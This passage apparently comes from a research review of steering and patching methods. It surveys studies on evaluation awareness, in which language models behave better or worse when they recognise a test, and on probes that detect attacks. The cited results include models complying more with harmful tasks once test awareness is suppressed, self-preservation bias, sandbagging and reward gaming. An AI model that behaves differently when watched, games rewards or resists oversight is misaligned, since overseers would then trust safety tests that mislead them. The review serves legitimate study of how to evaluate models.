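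Copying the last layer's output from the trained network into the original model would give the right answer for every input, but it would explain nothing because that output already contains the effects of all the changes. An intervention is informative only if the original model still has to compute part of the answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Earlier researchers had concluded that it reduces toxic output mainly by dampening a small set of "toxic neurons". *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this by setting those neurons in the original models to their values after training. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction, depending on the model, so most of the effect comes from other changes.

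Steering can also have a stronger effect than the fine-tuning it imitates. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's. Adding this difference to the original model made it give harmful answers to many kinds of request, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model did. The steered model complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused, and its harmful answers contained less irrelevant code. In the main experiments, the researchers added three times the average difference, which exaggerates the effect of training and may explain why the steered model was worse.

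Matching a fine-tuned model on one measure can hide differences on others. Gupta and colleagues added a single direction to the Llama base model, and the steered model followed wrong hints 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. But without a hint, the steered model answered only 40% of the same questions correctly, while the fine-tuned model answered 79% correctly.

Fixed vectors can do much better when they are trained and applied throughout the network. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), earlier researchers matched fully fine-tuned models by training one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. Where a vector is added within a layer also matters, since *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) found that steering after a whole transformer block can produce changes that steering straight after its MLP cannot. Activation changes can therefore imitate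 fine-tuning, but researchers who optimise them this way are doing another round of training rather than predicting what fine-tuning would do.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Cross-model activation patching can identify a component that transmits the effect of training even if training never changed that component. Suppose training changes only component A, and component B copies A's output. Patching B's activation from the trained model into the original model reproduces the new behaviour. B's activation differs between the two models only because A's does, so this result does not show that training changed B.

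Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying a component's weights instead. The input stays the same, and every other component keeps its original weights. The effect of patching component $c$ is

$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{original with trained weights for } c) - F(\text{original})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{original})},$$

where $F$ measures the behaviour or an internal signal associated with it. In the example, patching A's weights gives 1 and patching B's gives 0, whereas patching either component's activation would give 1.

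Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following. They measured how closely an activation matched a direction associated with following instructions, because no single next word shows whether a model is following an instruction. Their results suggest that components in early layers create the signal, attention heads in the middle layers combine and route it, and later components turn it into a response. Activation patching alone could have identified the middle heads as the source of a signal that they only pass on.

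Patching one component's weights at a time still misses the effects of joint changes. In the two-layer network, patching either weight raises the output from $x$ to $2x$, which is one third of the full increase. The two effects add up to two thirds, and the remaining third appears only when both weights change.

A similar experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how different the two kinds of evidence can be. Resetting the activations of a few heads reversed most of the changed answers, so those heads carry the effect of a hint. But copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a fine-tuned model barely changed how often it followed hints. Copying the fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model did make it follow hints more often, so copying weights can change this behavior. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the heads' inputs more than the heads themselves.

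They also compared models before and after a final round of reinforcement learning that made them more responsive to hints. This time they exchanged attention patterns, which are activations, in the six layers just below the heads that read the hint. For suggested answers, the exchange moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of responsiveness. Exchanging patterns in random sets of six layers, twenty sets in each of two model families, always moved it less than 30% of the way, but these sets excluded the layers with the most important heads. The result identifies where the later training takes effect, but only patching the weights could show which updates caused the effect.

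## Steering as a stand-in for deployment conditions

Even when developers test a fine-tuned model directly, it may behave differently than it does in use. The model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Some researchers therefore steer the model to reduce this awareness during tests, hoping to see how it would behave with real users. Because the steering is meant to imitate deployment, the experiment depends on how closely the two match.

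Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions tests in its written reasoning, which can miss awareness that the model doesn't verbalize. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

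### A model with a known deployment habit

To check whether steering restores deployment behaviour, a researcher has to know what that behaviour is. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to have a harmless habit of writing type hints in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described it as having this habit and taught it that a certain cue, the involvement of a fictional evaluation company, always means a test. They then strengthened the habit in test settings through expert iteration, which means training a model on its own outputs that show the desired behaviour.

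The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if deployed, even when the prompt contained the cue. The researchers computed the vector from the original model, before the extra training, by contrasting prompts about testing and deployment. It therefore can't simply be a direction for the type-hint habit, which the original model didn't have. A developer could likewise take a vector from an early version of a model and use it on the finished one.

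### Prompting compared with steering

Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model that doesn't depend on one cue. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol shows, for each answer, whether the model treated the prompt as a test.

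They tried to suppress the symbol with a vector of Hua and colleagues' design, and also by adding a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is not an evaluation | Told it is deployed | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% |
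| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but had little effect on exam questions, whose format strongly suggests a test. Adding a one-sentence statement about deployment to the prompt worked everywhere, but only with the right wording. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so this statement doesn't rule out a test.

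The sentence may work less well on a model that hides bad behaviour, because such a model might treat it as another sign of a test. The model tested here learned a rule about when to print a symbol, and the sentence states that the rule's condition isn't met. Steering's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model treating what it reads as true, but on the exam questions the cues in the prompt mostly had a stronger effect than the vector.

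The vector also failed to detect awareness. When Donnelly and colleagues used it to predict whether the symbol would appear, its median AUROC over four datasets was 0.485, about the same as guessing. The best of their ten probes (small classifiers that read activations) reached only 0.661. A direction that changes how a model responds to tests is therefore not necessarily the one it uses to recognise them.

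A direction can also distinguish test framings from deployment framings without having a measurable effect on behaviour when used for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.99 on familiar wordings and about 0.81 on new wordings matched for format. The layer that did best on the familiar wordings scored only 0.64 on the new ones, roughly the same as control measures. When the model was told to underperform, steering at a layer that had generalised well changed its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than random directions did. The steering was weak, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

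The fall from 0.99 to 0.81 is a reason to match formats before trusting an evaluation-awareness direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that classifiers for evaluation awareness can respond to the layout of benchmark questions rather than the setting. Steering with a direction that tracks layout would make the model treat an exam question as if it had a different layout, not make it act as if deployed.

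### Awareness that nobody trained in

The type-hint model learned about its habit from documents that stated it outright. Awareness that arises during ordinary training could depend on many cues and affect many kinds of behaviour, and nobody knows the correct result of suppressing it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a readable signal for being under evaluation in all six open-weight models it examined, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. In the Olmo models, whose developers release versions from each stage of training, the signal was already present after pretraining. It grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering kept growing with every later stage. A developer who tuned the strength of a steering vector on an early version could therefore steer the finished model more strongly than intended.

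In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates test from deployment changed its results on three tasks and modestly lowered its general accuracy. Random vectors of the same size reproduced none of the changes on the three tasks. So the direction has a specific influence, even in a model that nobody trained to behave differently when tested, but the experiment can't show that the new behaviour is what the model would do in deployment.

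*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed Hua and colleagues' approach to check whether models were hiding a bias towards self-preservation. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness of being tested left the measured bias nearly unchanged. Steering towards awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses with words about testing from 0.8% to 5.2%. The paper takes the first result as evidence that awareness wasn't hiding the bias. That is plausible, but the model showed so little visible awareness before steering that the experiment was a weak test of whether steering can uncover hidden behaviour.

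### Three models, three reactions

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that models can behave either better or worse when they recognise a test. The usual worry is that they behave better. The study covered three open models with 32 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers trained a classifier to tell reasoning about being tested from reasoning about the task. They then steered the models by changing weights rather than activations, adding the classifier's direction to, or subtracting it from, the 800 rows of MLP weights most aligned with it.

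They measured how often each model carried out harmful tasks with a simulated tool, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version with a real name, like Stanford University, and one with an obviously invented name, like Test University.

| Model | Names | Steered away from awareness | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
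| QwQ | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

A developer who took the steered-away figures as a forecast for deployment would conclude that ordinary tests overstate the danger from QwQ and Distill-Qwen, and understate the danger from Qwen3 by half. The experiment does not show whether either forecast is right. Qwen3 is the hardest to interpret, since steering in both directions raised its compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem read the large increase from suppressing awareness as a sign that awareness had been holding back harmful actions. But they allowed edits up to five times larger for suppressing awareness than for increasing it, so general damage to the model's refusals might explain part of the increase. Testing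 random edits of the same size would help separate these explanations.

All three unmodified models complied much more often when the names were invented, presumably because a forged transcript from Test University can't hurt anyone. This fits a distinction made in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulated environments to follow up a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute. A model may misbehave more than it would in deployment if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no consequences, but less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. A vector for "this is a test" could mix the two beliefs, and subtracting it would then have opposing effects on behaviour. In Abdelnabi and Salem's models, a direction trained only on awareness of evaluation also strongly changed how often the models called a scenario hypothetical.

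### Steering in system cards and the problem of controls

Developers already use this kind of steering on commercial models and report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a blog post about the card, suppressing internal directions for recognising a test increased misaligned behaviour, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting such a vector had raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in that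 model's activations and studied the effects of suppressing it.

An increase in misbehaviour could mean that awareness had been improving the test results, or that steering damaged the model's safety training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards other traits made attacks on it more successful, even with a vector for shorter answers.

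A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. gentic.news reports that the replication undermines the use of random or unrelated steering vectors as a neutral control. If unrelated vectors also change the blackmail rate, the effect of an awareness vector has to be compared with the effect of those vectors, not with the unsteered model.

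*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, the most evaluation-aware open model in its survey. Of the four strategies taken from Claude's model cards, only a contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new strategy could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harmfulness at every strength. If awareness controlled harmfulness, harmfulness should have risen in one direction and fallen in the other. The paper suggests that the new strategy's vector captures whether the model *mentions* awareness.

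*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 post, reports steering Qwen3.6-27B with a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model less truthful and, in some scenarios, more willing to take violent actions, while steering towards the human had the opposite effects. The post attributes this to a broad change of persona, as in the work on persona features. Steering towards the script did not increase flattery, and the model refused harmful requests about as often as before.

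A reply to the post repeated several tests and added a random vector of the same size. Each cell in the table gives the figure for steering at −0.3, then the figure for +0.3. For the original vector, −0.3 steers towards the human grader and +0.3 towards the script.

| Vector | Lethal action | Leaking information | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script or human grader | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 88.1% / 79.6% |
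| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

The random vector hardly affected truthfulness, so the original vector's effect there looks specific. But the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points. According to the reply, the two scenario tests are robust only at a third of this strength. Even at that lower strength, both vectors changed the leaking rate by 16 points, though the original vector had a 34-point effect on lethal action and the random vector only a 6-point effect. One random vector is also too few to show how much such effects vary.

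The reply then split the original vector into two parts, because the prompts had differed both in what the grader rewards and in whether the grader is a human or a machine. Violent and leaking behaviour changed with the part that represents rewarding exact correctness rather than overall quality. Exploiting the grading rules, untruthfulness and personality changed with the part that represents a machine grader rather than a human one. The label "automated grading" had covered two things with different effects, and an awareness vector built from a few contrasting sentences could easily combine different things in the same way.

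Comparisons with random vectors can rule out general damage from steering as the cause of a behaviour change, but they can't show that the steered state resembles deployment, particularly as strong steering can create states that no prompt produces. Finding ordinary prompts with the same effect would give some evidence of that resemblance. In the post's preliminary experiments, rewording prompts to look more or less like automatically graded tasks changed behaviour in the same direction as the vector.

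### Which changes broke production probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in actual use. Probes read activations without changing them, so this work does not directly test whether steering transfers. It does show what happens to an internal signal when the inputs change, which matters for steering because a steering vector depends on such signals keeping their meaning.

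The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The last column is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, asked to judge the request.

| Kind of attack | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
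| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +10 per token and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each, the average is still about −1, and the probe does not flag the request. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed only 3.0% of attacks in long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. The signal therefore survived the change in length, and only the method of reading it failed, much as with the moving offset in the example of the grammatical head.

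Fixing one failure can cause another. Some probes that used the single highest-scoring token caught every attack in long prompts, but one of them flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts. Another missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks and 2.7% of those spread over several turns, but it flagged 44.0% of long harmless prompts and 70.5% of harmless conversations about security. The four classifiers in the table raised far fewer false alarms, but each missed at least a fifth of the rewritten attacks. The three probes among them also did poorly on conversations of several turns, even though their training data included some. These figures come from curated and partly synthetic test sets, not live traffic, but Google DeepMind used the findings to develop the probes it now runs in Gemini products.

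How well a probe transfers also depends on what it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. On synthetic conversations, the AUROC was 0.98 for recognising high-stakes situations and 0.80 for recognising whether a reply follows instructions. On real samples, these fell to 0.87 and 0.59, so testing only on synthetic data would have overestimated transfer for both.

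### From simulation to a physical robot

Robots offer a more direct test of steering, because we can see whether the robot reaches its goal. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (September 2026) transferred a steering vector from a simulator to a real robot. They used AwareVLN, a model that receives camera images and a written instruction, and either chooses a movement immediately or writes out its reasoning first.

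In simulation, switching from the camera used in training to the robot's fisheye camera cut the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. The researchers built a steering vector by contrasting decisions with and without reasoning, using only simulated images from the original camera. Adding this vector at the first output token raised the share with the fisheye camera to 90% at a strength of 2 and 100% at a strength of 4. Random vectors left the share between 1.6% and 3.0%, so the effect was specific to the steering vector, and it carried over to a camera that wasn't used to build the vector.

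On the physical robot, the researchers ran over 40 trials in eight places with 12 instructions. Each trial started with the unmodified model, and a human operator switched steering on if the model committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. The success rate was 37.2% for the unmodified model and 74.4% with steering. These percentages would fit 43 trials, with the unmodified model succeeding in 16 and steering leading to success in 16 of the other 27.

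This shows that a vector from simulation can be useful in the physical world, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the vector. The 74.4% includes the trials that succeeded without steering, and in the others the robot got a second chance that the unmodified model never had. The random-vector control was run only in simulation, so nobody knows how many robots would have recovered after a random push or a restart. And since the operator steered only after a failure, we can't tell whether steering would have made some of the successful trials fail. Randomly assigning each failed robot to the real vector, a random one or no steering would have separated the vector's effect from that of a random push or a restart, with little extra effort.

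The robot's task is also easier to check than a safety claim about a language model. Makowski and colleagues could see whether the robot arrived. A developer who steers against evaluation awareness wants the model to behave as it would have with real users, but has no such behavior to compare against until the model is deployed.

### Checking a forecast after release

Developers can make that comparison later if they write down a forecast first. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this without intervening on the model's internals. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations.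 Evaluation awareness was close to its real-traffic level in the simulated conversations, but much further from that level in traditional tests.

Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. But for GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed the predictions before looking at the production figures, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

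Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the largest errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the main cause was an imperfect copy of the model's working environment, such as its tools, rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So a test can differ from deployment even when it uses real prompts and an unmodified model, and steering adds another possible source of error.

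Developers could check steering in the same way. They would measure the rate of each misbehaviour with the awareness vector, with several random vectors and with no steering, then compare all three sets of rates with those after release. If the awareness vector's rates came closest over several releases, that would be good evidence that steering with it imitates deployment for those behaviours.

The best available way to confirm a steered result before release is to find the same behaviour without steering. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, make simulated tests harder to tell from deployment by generating several versions of each step and refining them with the tested model's criticism. They also run coding tests inside the kind of software that surrounds a deployed agent. If a steered model sabotages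 its task and the unsteered model does the same in a more realistic test, the finding no longer depends on the steering vector. If the unsteered model behaves well, the sabotage could be an artefact of steering, or the unsteered model could still have recognised the test.

Rare behaviour is harder to confirm at any stage. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 replies, but a model that misbehaves much less often than that could still do serious harm. A behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances may also be absent from both the earlier conversations and the first weeks of real use. For these cases, researchers still know the right answer in advance only when they have trained the habit into the model, and the habits they have tested so far are using type hints and using a punctuation mark.
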